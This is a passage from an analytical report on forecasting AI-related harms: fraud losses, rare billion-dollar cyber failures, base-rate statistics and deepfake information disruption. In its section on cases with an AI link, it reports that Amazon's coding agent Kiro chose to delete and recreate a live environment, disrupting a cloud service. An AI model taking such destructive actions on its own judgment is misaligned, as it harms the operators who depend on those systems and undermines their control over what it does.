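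Both series rose every year, but they confirm each other less than independent measures would, because both depend on people deciding to complain and some victims complain to both agencies. A publicity campaign that encouraged people to report scams could raise both totals.

Surveys avoid this problem because they also reach people who never complained, but the existing ones can't yet show a trend. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) puts losses at $42.7 billion or more for 2024, and Gallup puts them at $68 billion for 2025. These estimates aren't comparable, because the Aspen Institute counted only money that victims did not get back, while Gallup counted the original loss. The surveys also seem to have defined scams very differently, since a third of adults in the Aspen Institute's survey said they had experienced one, compared with only 6% in Gallup's. Repeating either survey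 every year would give forecasters a much better check on IC3 than the FTC can.

### Are deepfake investment scams becoming more effective?

Rising losses do not show whether each scam attempt has become more dangerous, and Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake investment scams aimed at Americans.

Even the number of victims was hard to establish. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2025 entries involved between 23 and 970,166 victims, a range too wide to be useful. IC3 had no AI category in 2024, so Mengesha and colleagues instead used complaints about all investment fraud, which rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, a factor of 1.5.

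Exposure was worse. The best measure would be the number of deepfake investment pitches that reached Americans, including those that they ignored. No such count exists, and the available substitutes lead to opposite conclusions:

| Measure of exposure | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Implied change in harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use the internet | None | Up about 50% |
| Deepfake fraud attempts at contact centres | Up 1,300% | Down about 90% |

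Scammers could reach about 249 million internet users, but that figure doesn't measure how many they tried to reach. The figure for contact centres comes from the cybersecurity industry and concerns calls to companies, not investment pitches to individuals. It may also reflect better detection. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that exposure is growing faster than harm, which would mean each attempt is becoming less effective, but they don't trust the data enough to say so formally.

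If Gallup repeated its survey each year, forecasters could follow the success rate of scams in general. Gallup found that 41% of adults noticed a scam attempt at least once a day, which comes to at least 38 billion attempts a year. With 15.1 million victims, that is no more than about one victim for every 2,500 attempts. The success rate of deepfakes would still be difficult to measure, because people would have to recognise a fake in a message they had deleted or a call they had cut short.

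If AI let scammers make many more attempts, the number of victims could grow even as the success rate fell. Forecasting total yearly fraud losses is therefore easier than forecasting attempts and success rates separately.

### A forecast from four years of losses

IC3's reported losses for the last four years were:

| Year | Losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
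| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.877 billion | 26% |

The simplest forecast assumes that losses will keep growing at their average rate. Growth compounds, so it is best to average the logarithms of the yearly growth factors:

(ln 1.214 + ln 1.328 + ln 1.258) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.2355

This is growth of e^0.2355 − 1, or about 27% a year. At that rate, losses would reach about $26.4 billion in 2026 and, after six years of growth, about $86 billion in 2031.

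An interval has to allow for two kinds of error. Growth will vary from year to year, as it has already, and the estimated average may itself be wrong. The second error matters more over long periods because it repeats every year. If *s* is the standard deviation of the three logarithms, about 0.045, then the standard error of a forecast *h* years ahead is

*s* × √(*h* + *h*²/3).

The 90% interval extends 2.92 standard errors either side of the central forecast. This multiplier comes from Student's *t*-distribution with two degrees of freedom. It is larger than the 1.645 that would apply with a lot of data, because *s* is also poorly known when estimated from only three growth rates. For 2026 the standard error is 0.052, so the interval extends 0.153 either side of the central forecast on the logarithmic scale, which is $22.7 billion to $30.8 billion. For 2031 the standard error is 0.192,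 and the interval is about $49 billion to $150 billion.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that growth will keep varying around one fixed average. Four data points are too few to test this assumption, and the forecast depends heavily on the starting year. Losses reported to IC3 were $4.2 billion in 2020 and grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. Starting in 2020 instead of 2022 would raise average growth to 38% a year and the forecast for 2031 to $143 billion.

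Growth can also stop. The FBI's chart of past losses shows about $1 billion for both 2010 and 2015, and losses then quadrupled in the next five years. A forecaster who had only the 2010 and 2015 figures would have predicted no growth.

### What the experts expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its experts the same question in May and June 2026, having them forecast losses reported to IC3 under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares their median forecasts, from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with two simple extrapolations. In one, losses keep growing by 27% a year, and in the other they rise by $4.3 billion a year, as they did in 2025.

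| Forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 27% a year | $26 billion | $42 billion | $86 billion |
| Extra $4.3 billion a year | $25 billion | $34 billion | $47 billion |
| Experts, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' median forecasts under slow progress nearly match a straight line extended from the last two years. Under rapid progress, they expect a big jump in 2026, then growth slowing to about 12% a year between 2028 and 2031. Both medians for 2031 are below the $86 billion that a constant growth rate would produce, but the experts give a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

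Their forecast of $31 billion for 2026 looks too high. Losses would have to grow 48%, which last happened in 2022, and the forecast is just above the 90% interval. The year was also almost half over when the experts answered. The two medians for 2026 are $6 billion apart, even though whether AI is extremely capable in 2030 should make little difference to what scammers stole in 2026. The FBI will probably publish the 2026 total in April 2027, and around $26 billion would fit both the slow-progress median and the trend.

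There are good reasons to expect growth to slow by 2031. If IC3 still captures the share of losses implied by Gallup's estimate for 2025, $86 billion in reported losses would mean scammers took about $280 billion from individuals. That is about $1,100 for every American adult, up from $270 in 2025. Banks, phone companies and governments would probably take much stronger measures before losses got that high. The average loss per investment fraud complaint also fell by about 13% in 2025. This may mean scammers are running short of people with large savings, although it could also mean more people with small losses are complaining.

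The main argument for higher forecasts is that *reported* losses could grow a lot even if fraud doesn't. If IC3's figures capture only about a quarter of the money lost, a simpler form or a rule that banks must pass on complaints could double the total. Many of the experts also expect deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to increase fraud, and those with high forecasts argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders. If AI agents can soon run whole scams without human workers, gangs will no longer be limited by the number of people they can force to type messages.

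Some slowdown seems more likely than another six years of growth at 27%. But the slow-progress median of $46 billion requires average growth to fall to 14% a year, about half its recent rate, and it is below the lower end of the 90% interval. A total between $50 billion and $85 billion seems more likely than a lower or higher one, though the recent data give reason to take $100 billion seriously.

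The experts expect losses in 2031 to be $24 billion (52%) higher if AI progress is rapid. This difference between their two scenarios may be more informative than either forecast, because it estimates the effect of better AI without anyone having to decide which scams involved AI. But it only reflects what experts believe, and nobody will be able to check it directly, since only one of the scenarios can happen.

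### Deloitte's $40 billion

In the best-known forecast of AI fraud, Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Quartz (2024) described these sums as losses in banking. Readers could also easily assume that AI fraud had already cost $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte's short note on its method suggests that neither reading is right. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in IC3's data by how much generative AI could increase the risk, then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for criminals' adoption of AI. IC3's total for all internet crime in 2023 was $12.5 billion, so Deloitte's starting figure seems to include nearly everything that victims reported to the FBI, whether or not AI was involved. The $40 billion is therefore a forecast of total losses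 if criminals use AI heavily, not of losses to AI fraud alone.

Deloitte based the growth rates on professional judgement and historical trends, and did not publish them for each type of fraud. The annual growth rate it gives, 32%, is also slightly too low to bring $12.3 billion to $40 billion by 2027. That would take growth of 34% a year, while 32% would produce only about $37 billion.

The $40 billion projection has done well so far as a forecast of IC3's total. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion implies $16.2 billion for 2024 and $21.4 billion for 2025, and the actual totals were $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Reaching $40 billion in 2027 would now take two years of 38% growth, while the recent average rate would lead to about $33 billion. The conservative scenario, which Biometric Update puts at about $22 billion for 2027, will probably prove too low, since losses almost reached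 that level in 2025.

The $40 billion would look implausible as a forecast of AI fraud, because losses in complaints that mention AI would have to grow 45-fold between 2025 and 2027 to reach it.

Deloitte's forecast for email fraud is a better test of its reasoning, because language models are good at writing convincing emails. Deloitte estimated that losses to email fraud involving generative AI could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. Losses to business email compromise grew only about 4% a year, from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025. Even if AI were involved in every case, losses would have to nearly double in both 2026 and 2027 to reach Deloitte's figure. The overall total has kept pace with the forecast largely because of investment fraud, which accounted for almost half of the increase in 2025.

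## How can the chance of a rare, costly infrastructure failure or cyberattack be estimated?

Fraud is common enough that a forecaster can extrapolate from past yearly totals. Single digital failures that cost more than $1 billion are much rarer, and AI played no known part in the most famous ones. An estimate of how often AI will cause such a failure therefore has to start from failures with other causes.

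### The record without AI

In June 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion, which Breached.Company, a cybersecurity site, still lists as the world record. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure, which was not an attack, grounded flights and interrupted hospital care. Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion.

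In late August 2025 hackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production in Britain for about five weeks. The attack cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to DW.

The first of these three figures covers the whole world, the second a few hundred large American companies, and the third one country's economy. A forecaster who wants to count every event above some size needs a common measure.

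The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that began work in February 2025, rates cyber events in Britain from 1 to 5, much as meteorologists rate hurricanes. The rating depends on financial losses and the number of organisations affected. Category 1 starts at losses of £100 million and Category 5 at more than £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. IT Brew (2025) reports that an event with losses above £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations is a Category 5. Losses include interrupted business, response costs and extortion payments, but not regulatory fines.

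In dollars, Category 1 starts at about $130 million and Category 5 at about $6.6 billion, so the scale fits well within the mid-severity band.

The centre rated two events in 2025. It put the Jaguar Land Rover attack in Category 3. According to National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event*, it put the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in Category 2, with losses of £270 million to £440 million. The centre treated these two attacks as one event, partly because one group claimed responsibility. It left out the attack on a third retailer, Harrods, at around the same time. If it had rated each attack separately, the year's count could have been higher and the average loss lower.

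Each rating takes a lot of work. Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* reports that four to six people, led by two actuaries, spent more than a month on the Jaguar Land Rover attack. The company could not comment, so they used public data and interviewed its suppliers. Five experts then reviewed the result in a half-day workshop. The estimated loss was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* gives a loss of about £108 million a week for five weeks, or only £540 million in total. Most of the estimate therefore depends on losses that are harder to measure, such as those of thousands of suppliers and dealers.

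In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) praised these assessments but noted that the centre still had to validate them against later data. The scale measures an event's size, not its cause, so a forecaster has to judge AI's part in each event separately. The scale covers only Britain for now, though the centre plans to start a US operation in 2027.

### Two cases with an AI link

Amazon disputes that its coding agent Kiro caused the 13-hour disruption to its cloud business in December 2025. The Standard, summarising the Financial Times, reports that engineers let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

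Amazon blames an access setting that gave the engineer's role too much power, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon has an interest in defending its product. But customers could easily contradict a false claim about which services went down, so Amazon's account of the scale is more credible than its account of the cause.

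The scale of the event matters more for estimating the rate of costly failures. If Amazon's account is right, the loss was almost certainly far below tens of millions of dollars, and a forecaster who counted the event as a major AI-caused cloud outage would overstate the rate. The event is better evidence of how a larger failure might start. It may also have made a larger failure less likely, because Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

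AI can also contribute to an outage without changing any system itself. When several outages hit Amazon's shopping site in 2026, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed bad advice from an AI tool. The tool had taken the advice from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied that AI-written code caused any of the outages.

The second case could have been much larger. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws together called PHP2Shell. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws were more than ten years old. Researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. In 2026 another team, with help from AI, showed that attackers could use the flaws to take over servers.

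Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI said AI had found the problem before attackers did. The margin was small, because several security companies saw attempted attacks before the fixes came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Many organisations took their own websites offline. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that this was a precaution and does not show that the sites had been hacked. By 30 October Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. On 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction.

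This case is hard to count in a record of AI-related losses. The shutdowns cost money, and without AI they would probably not have happened in October 2026. But AI also helped remove a danger that had existed for a decade. The case would be minor in a record of losses alone, but it might be the most serious so far if the record included near misses.

### From a rate to a probability

Suppose that failures above some size happen independently at a steady rate of *r* a year. To find the chance of at least one in *t* years, divide the period into *m* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about *rt*/*m* of containing a failure, so the chance that they are all empty is

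(1 − *rt*/*m*)^*m*.

As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*). The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − e^(−*rt*).

Three failures cost more than $1 billion each in the nine years from 2017 to 2025 (NotPetya, the CrowdStrike outage and the Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack), or about 0.33 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years would be 1 − e^(−1.67), or about 81%.

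This estimate depends on some arbitrary choices. The three cases are the best known, and a thorough search would find more. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments, would probably qualify, which would raise the five-year chance to 89%. The period also starts in 2017 only because NotPetya happened that year. Starting in 2018 would leave two of the original three failures in eight years and lower the chance to 71%. A better method is to choose the period and the threshold before looking for events.

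All these figures are high, so another billion-dollar digital failure by the early 2030s is likely whatever happens with AI. A forecast of AI harm depends on the share of such failures that AI will cause, which can't be estimated from a record of failures that didn't involve AI. If AI causes a tenth of them, the rate of AI-caused failures is 0.033 a year, compared with 0.33 for all failures, and the chance of at least one in five years is 15%. If AI causes half, that chance is 57%.

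### When nothing has happened yet

A forecaster could instead count only failures caused by AI. Suppose that AI has not caused any failure costing $1 billion in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The observed rate is then zero, but that does not mean that the risk is zero.

The usual solution is to ask how high the rate could be without making the quiet record too surprising. With a rate of *r*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5% gives

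*r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no failures have occurred, the 95% upper bound on the yearly failure rate is about three divided by the number of years observed, which statisticians call the rule of three. After four years without a failure, the bound is 0.75 failures a year, so the record is still consistent with a 53% chance of at least one failure next year.

To get a best guess rather than a bound, one common convention is to assume that half an event has happened, which gives 0.5/4 = 0.125 events a year and a chance of about 12% next year. This estimate depends mostly on the convention, so someone who expected AI failures to be much rarer could reasonably give a lower one.

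Growing use of AI weakens the evidence further. Suppose that AI use doubles every year, so that the four years contained 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of it. That makes 15 units without a failure, and the upper bound is 3/15 = 0.2 failures per unit. Next year will bring 16 units, more than the previous four years combined. At the upper bound, we should expect 3.2 failures and a 96% chance of at least one, so four years without a failure are compatible with almost any forecast for the fifth.

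A long period without serious incidents can end suddenly. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recorded no "highly significant" incidents between July 2022 and the end of 2025, then three in the first three months of 2026 (*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*).

The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3/3.5, or about 0.86 a year, which is 0.21 a quarter. Even at that rate, the chance of three or more incidents in one quarter is about one in 700. The three incidents may have shared a cause and so not been independent. The underlying rate may have risen, or the agency may have judged severity differently. The cluster could also be a coincidence, because anyone who searches many countries' records will find an unusual quarter somewhere.

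Over the same two quarters, the number of incidents that needed the agency's specialist help fell from 90 to 77. A forecaster relying on the count of ordinary incidents would have had no warning that the worst kind was about to return.

### How much rarer are larger losses?

Smaller failures are more common, so forecasters often estimate their rate and use it to work out the rate of larger ones. This requires an assumption about how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. For heavy-tailed losses the usual assumption is a power law:

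rate above *L* = rate above *L*₀ × (*L*/*L*₀)^(−*a*).

*L*₀ is a loss threshold that events exceed at a known rate, and *a* is the tail exponent. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the rate by 10^*a*. A small exponent means a heavy tail, in which huge losses are not much rarer than large ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has had eight digital failures costing at least $100 million in ten years, or 0.8 a year. With an exponent of 0.7, each tenfold increase in the threshold divides the rate by about 5. The rate is then 0.16 a year for losses above $1 billion and 0.032 a year for losses above $10 billion. Over ten years, the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 1 − e^(−0.32), or about 27%. The table gives the ten-year chances for three exponents:

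| Loss of at least | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 80% | 55% | 22% |
| $10 billion | 27% | 8% | 0.8% |
| $100 billion | 6% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

All three columns are based on the same eight events. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of less than four for a $1 billion loss, but by a factor of about 250 for a $100 billion loss.

The exponent also determines whether large or ordinary failures cause most of the damage. If it is 0.7, losses ten times as large are only a fifth as common, so each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much expected damage as the one before. The average loss would be infinite if nothing limited the size of a failure. The size of the economy, at least, does limit it, but an average of past losses would still be almost useless because the largest event would dominate it. If the exponent is 1.5, each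 tenfold increase adds only about a third as much expected damage as the one before, so ordinary failures matter more.

To estimate the exponent from *n* past losses, a forecaster can divide *n* by the sum of ln(*L*/*L*₀) over the events. For NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover, with a threshold of $1 billion, this gives

3 ÷ (ln 10 + ln 5.4 + ln 2.5) ≈ 0.61.

With only three events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 1.5, which covers every column of the table. The estimate of 0.61 is probably also too low. People remember the largest failures best, so a list of famous cases makes the tail look heavier than it is.

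Data breaches are common enough to allow a much tighter estimate. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal records lost in each breach. The first column would apply if financial losses rose in proportion to the number of records lost. If a breach of ten times as many records costs only five times as much, the exponent for money is 0.7 ÷ log₁₀(5), or about 1. In the example above, that change alone cuts the ten-year chance of a $10 billion loss from 27% to 8%. Breaches may also be a poor guide to stopped factories and grounded aircraft, where the damage comes from lost output.

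### Building the estimate from parts

The other approach is to estimate each of the factors that produce a loss and multiply them together. It needs no record of past AI-caused disasters. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, for threats ranging from amateur email fraud to sabotage of infrastructure and spying by the most capable states. In each of them,

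expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To succeed, an attacker has to complete a series of steps. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance of success.

In a hypothetical example, if 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year and 5% of attempts succeed, there will be 50 successes a year. At $2 million each, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises by a factor of 1.5⁴, to about $506 million. Because the factors are multiplied, modest increases or errors in each one can greatly raise the estimate.

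#### Who supplied the numbers

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, drawing on past cases, crime data and reviews by specialists. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks from two tests of hacking ability. Because the estimates are tied to measurable abilities, a reader can update them when a stronger model appears.

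Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They answered again after a discussion led by superforecasters. One model alone required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the nine worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small companies.

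Murray and colleagues also simulated experts for all nine models by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five invented professional backgrounds and having it estimate the same factors. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

A program then picked one expert at a time, drew a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of losses that reflected each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

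#### What the models found

In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and it rose most for amateur email fraud. The estimates were higher still for an AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks chosen from the two tests. No single factor explained the increases across all the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimates for the stronger system are probably closer to the present.

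In the other two models, which covered spying by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. However, part of the reduction seems to come from how they described their uncertainty. The models calculate the average of many of the ranges as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

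Suppose the baseline range for damage runs from $1 million to $21 million, with a most likely value of $2 million and an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert narrows the range to $1–3 million, the average drops to $2 million. The expected loss falls by 60%, even though the most likely value is still $2 million. Murray and colleagues noticed this narrowing in several models.

The human and simulated experts can be compared only on the model of small-company ransomware. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the humans' estimate of the total increase was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The other eight models use only simulated experts, so they may well understate the increase.

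The human experts were not obviously reliable either. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. On a question about how much AI would help attackers, one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

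Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts. The models leave out defenders' responses on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster, though the PHP case is an exception. The method also fails for attacks that nobody attempts today, because any multiple of a zero baseline is zero.

#### From an expected loss to a probability

An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from frequent small attacks or from a rare disaster, and the models do not distinguish between the two. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and they recommend estimating that tail separately.

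A forecaster can estimate this chance by combining the two approaches. In the invented example, attackers succeeded 50 times a year. If one success in 10,000 costs more than $1 billion, such losses occur an average of 0.005 times a year, and the chance of at least one next year is 0.5%. With AI, the number of successes rises to about 169 a year. If AI also doubles the share that cost more than $1 billion, to one in 5,000, the chance rises to 3.3%.

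The one-in-10,000 figure is the hardest to estimate here. No expert has seen enough attacks to know it, so forecasters have to infer it from the largest past losses. Building the overall estimate from parts makes the assumptions easier to see and dispute, but it still requires a record of large failures.

### A fall that may not have happened

Even when events are common enough to count, the record can suggest the wrong trend. The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches worldwide. It recorded 117 breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees in the year to October 2024 and 50 the next year, a fall of 57%. Over the same period, breaches across the whole financial sector rose 40%, from 927 to 1,300.

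Mengesha and colleagues think the fall more likely came from noise and a change in who supplied the data than from large firms becoming much safer while smaller ones suffered more attacks. Verizon gets its cases from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and others, and these sources change from year to year.

This can reverse a trend. Suppose one contributor, which specialised in large banks, supplied 80 of the 117 breaches in the first year and then left, while the remaining contributors recorded 37 that year and 50 the next. The total would fall by 57%, even though breaches recorded by the remaining contributors rose by 35%.

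Verizon also did not know the size of the firm in 648 of the sector's breaches in the first year and 892 in the second. If 10% of those breaches in the first year and 18% in the second were at large firms, the true totals for large firms would be about 182 and 211, which is a rise instead of a fall.

The data also omit most failed attacks. At large financial firms, about 87% of recorded incidents were confirmed breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. Attackers are very unlikely to succeed that often. Firms probably deal with minor incidents themselves and call in outside investigators only when they suspect that data has leaked. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate the "chance of success" in a model like the one by Murray and colleagues.

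If the publisher breaks the data down by contributor, a forecaster should compare only the contributors that supplied data in both years. Otherwise, the sector's total is the safer series because losing one specialist contributor affects it less. In this case, the total would also have given a better idea of the trend's direction.

### When does the past stop being a guide?

A past rate reflects what attackers were able and willing to do at the time. The PHP flaws caused no recorded losses for more than ten years because nobody knew how to exploit them. A forecaster who relied on that record would have rated the danger as very low until the month when much of the web needed emergency repairs. Nobody knows how many other old flaws AI can turn into working attacks, and the number can't be inferred from past losses.

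The baselines in Murray and colleagues' models have a similar problem, because much of the data is two or three years old. Such data can be used to describe the world without AI, but it is not suited to forecasting. In May 2024 a leading AI model solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of their two tests, and by October 2025 another solved 55%. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI, and Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments can vary wildly from year to year.

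Some risks depend on a single decision, so they have no useful base rate. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, has gained access to infrastructure in the United States and Asia, apparently to prepare for future attacks. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, told Computer Weekly that an attack using this access would be a Category 5 event. Counting previous Category 5 events would do little to help estimate the likelihood of such an attack, which depends mostly on whether China's government sees a reason to act.

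A forecaster could instead estimate the chance of a serious conflict and then the chance of such an attack if one breaks out. The second probability should not be close to 100%. Martin also recalled that many people expected Russia to launch a wave of cyberattacks on Western companies after it invaded Ukraine, and that the wave never came.

Forecasters can check an old rate by calculating how likely recent events would be if it still held, as with New Zealand's three incidents. A probability of one in 700 is a good reason to look for a change in the rate. But for the rarest failures this check comes too late, since the first event to reveal a change may be the disaster itself. Forecasters then have to watch for earlier signs, such as AI systems completing tasks that used to stop attackers.

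Some parts of an old record go out of date faster than others. AI may change how often hackers break into a car company, but a week without production costs the company about the same whoever wrote the malware. A forecaster can therefore keep using past losses to estimate the damage from a stopped factory while revising the estimate of how often factories stop. Past losses would understate the damage if AI let attackers stop many factories at once, because suppliers and customers could no longer turn to the ones still running.

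## Can information disruption be measured well enough to forecast?

After a cyberattack, investigators can add up lost sales and repair bills. False information rarely leaves a bill, so a forecaster has to decide which stage of the harm to count. There are four candidates:

- items: the false pictures, recordings, videos and answers that people and machines produce
- reach: the number of people who see or hear them
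- belief: the number of people who change their minds, either about the subject or about which sources to trust
- consequences: the events that follow, such as a fall in share prices, a panic or an annulled election

Data on items are plentiful. They include Abraham and colleagues' deepfake series, which appears to have a break in 2022, and, in effect, the OECD's themes of media coverage. Social media companies know the reach of the content they carry but publish only part of that data. Measuring belief requires a survey or an experiment. Consequences are easy to see but rare, and someone still has to show that the false information caused them.

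A forecast of one measure is a poor guide to the others. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes in one year, each with 500 viewers, and the next year make a single fake with five million viewers. The number of fakes falls by 99.9%, but their total reach rises tenfold.

### A fake explosion and a real dip

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture supposedly showing smoke beside the Pentagon spread from Facebook to Twitter accounts with millions of followers. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and rebounded as news emerged that the picture was a hoax.

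Even the size of this fall is uncertain. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) puts it at 0.15%. The fact-checking site Snopes cites a drop of 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user's tweet. A viral post that WSB-TV reproduced claimed a fall of 30 points and a "$500 billion market cap swing". Thirty points would have been about 0.7% of the index, which was near 4,190.

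The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so a fall of 0.3% briefly erased about $100 billion in market value. That amount is at the top of the mid-severity band, but few people would call the fall a $100 billion harm, because the value came back within minutes and the losses of anyone who sold at the bottom went to buyers as gains. A forecasting question about market falls therefore needs a threshold well above 0.3%, or a minimum duration.

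It is also hard to show that the picture caused the fall. If daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, and prices move randomly through a trading day of 390 minutes, the standard deviation over five minutes is

1% × √(5/390) ≈ 0.11%.

On that assumption, a five-minute fall of 0.15% or more would happen about seven times a day, and one of 0.3% or more about once every three days. The timing of the fall and the movements in other markets are better evidence than its size. The Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* describes those movements as typical of times when investors are frightened.

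However, the index had already returned to positive territory at 10:11, according to Anadolu Agency, while the fact-checker Kertscher notes that the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30. Traders may have spotted the fake before the denial, or part of the dip may have had another cause. Snopes says only that the picture "may have" caused the dip, and that AI may have made the picture.

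### Fake voices before elections

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. His party came second with 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 23%, and some commentators have since called this the first election that a deepfake swung.

The recording alone could explain the gap only if about one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's supporters had switched to Smer within two days, or more than one in five had stayed at home. One recording is unlikely to have had so large an effect, though a smaller effect is quite possible. To measure it, researchers would have needed to question the same voters before and after they heard the fake.

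In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the presidential primary and save their votes for November. The American Prospect (2026) judges that fakes like this one had limited impact. Biden won the primary easily, so the call did not change the winner, but the result does not show how many people stayed home because of it.

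The consequence in Romania was much larger, but AI's role in it is unclear. In December 2024 the country's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the little-known Călin Georgescu had won after a campaign on TikTok. The judges cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, but they did not establish how many votes AI had changed. Undeclared funding and coordinated accounts might have had the same effect without AI. A forecaster could therefore record this case in a count of annulled elections, but not in a count of votes changed by AI.

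### What people expected of 2024

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published that January, about 1,500 surveyed experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report warned that AI would make the problem worse. In the United States, 16 states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to PolitiFact, and the federal Election Assistance Commission published a guide for officials. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) reports that many people had predicted the presidential race would be the first "AI election".

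The Forum's experts ranked risks by severity, without naming an event or giving a probability, and the category includes lies that people spread without AI. Their ranking therefore could not be scored as a forecast, and the 2024 elections could neither confirm nor refute it.

The more dramatic predictions failed. Tech Brew found little clear-cut evidence that AI had affected the American result. According to Vice, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. The simplest explanation is that people overestimated the danger. The American Prospect points out that AI pictures were still fairly easy to spot in 2024, for instance by their extra fingers, and that campaigns feared a backlash for using AI. The new laws and warnings may also have helped, but this is hard to test.

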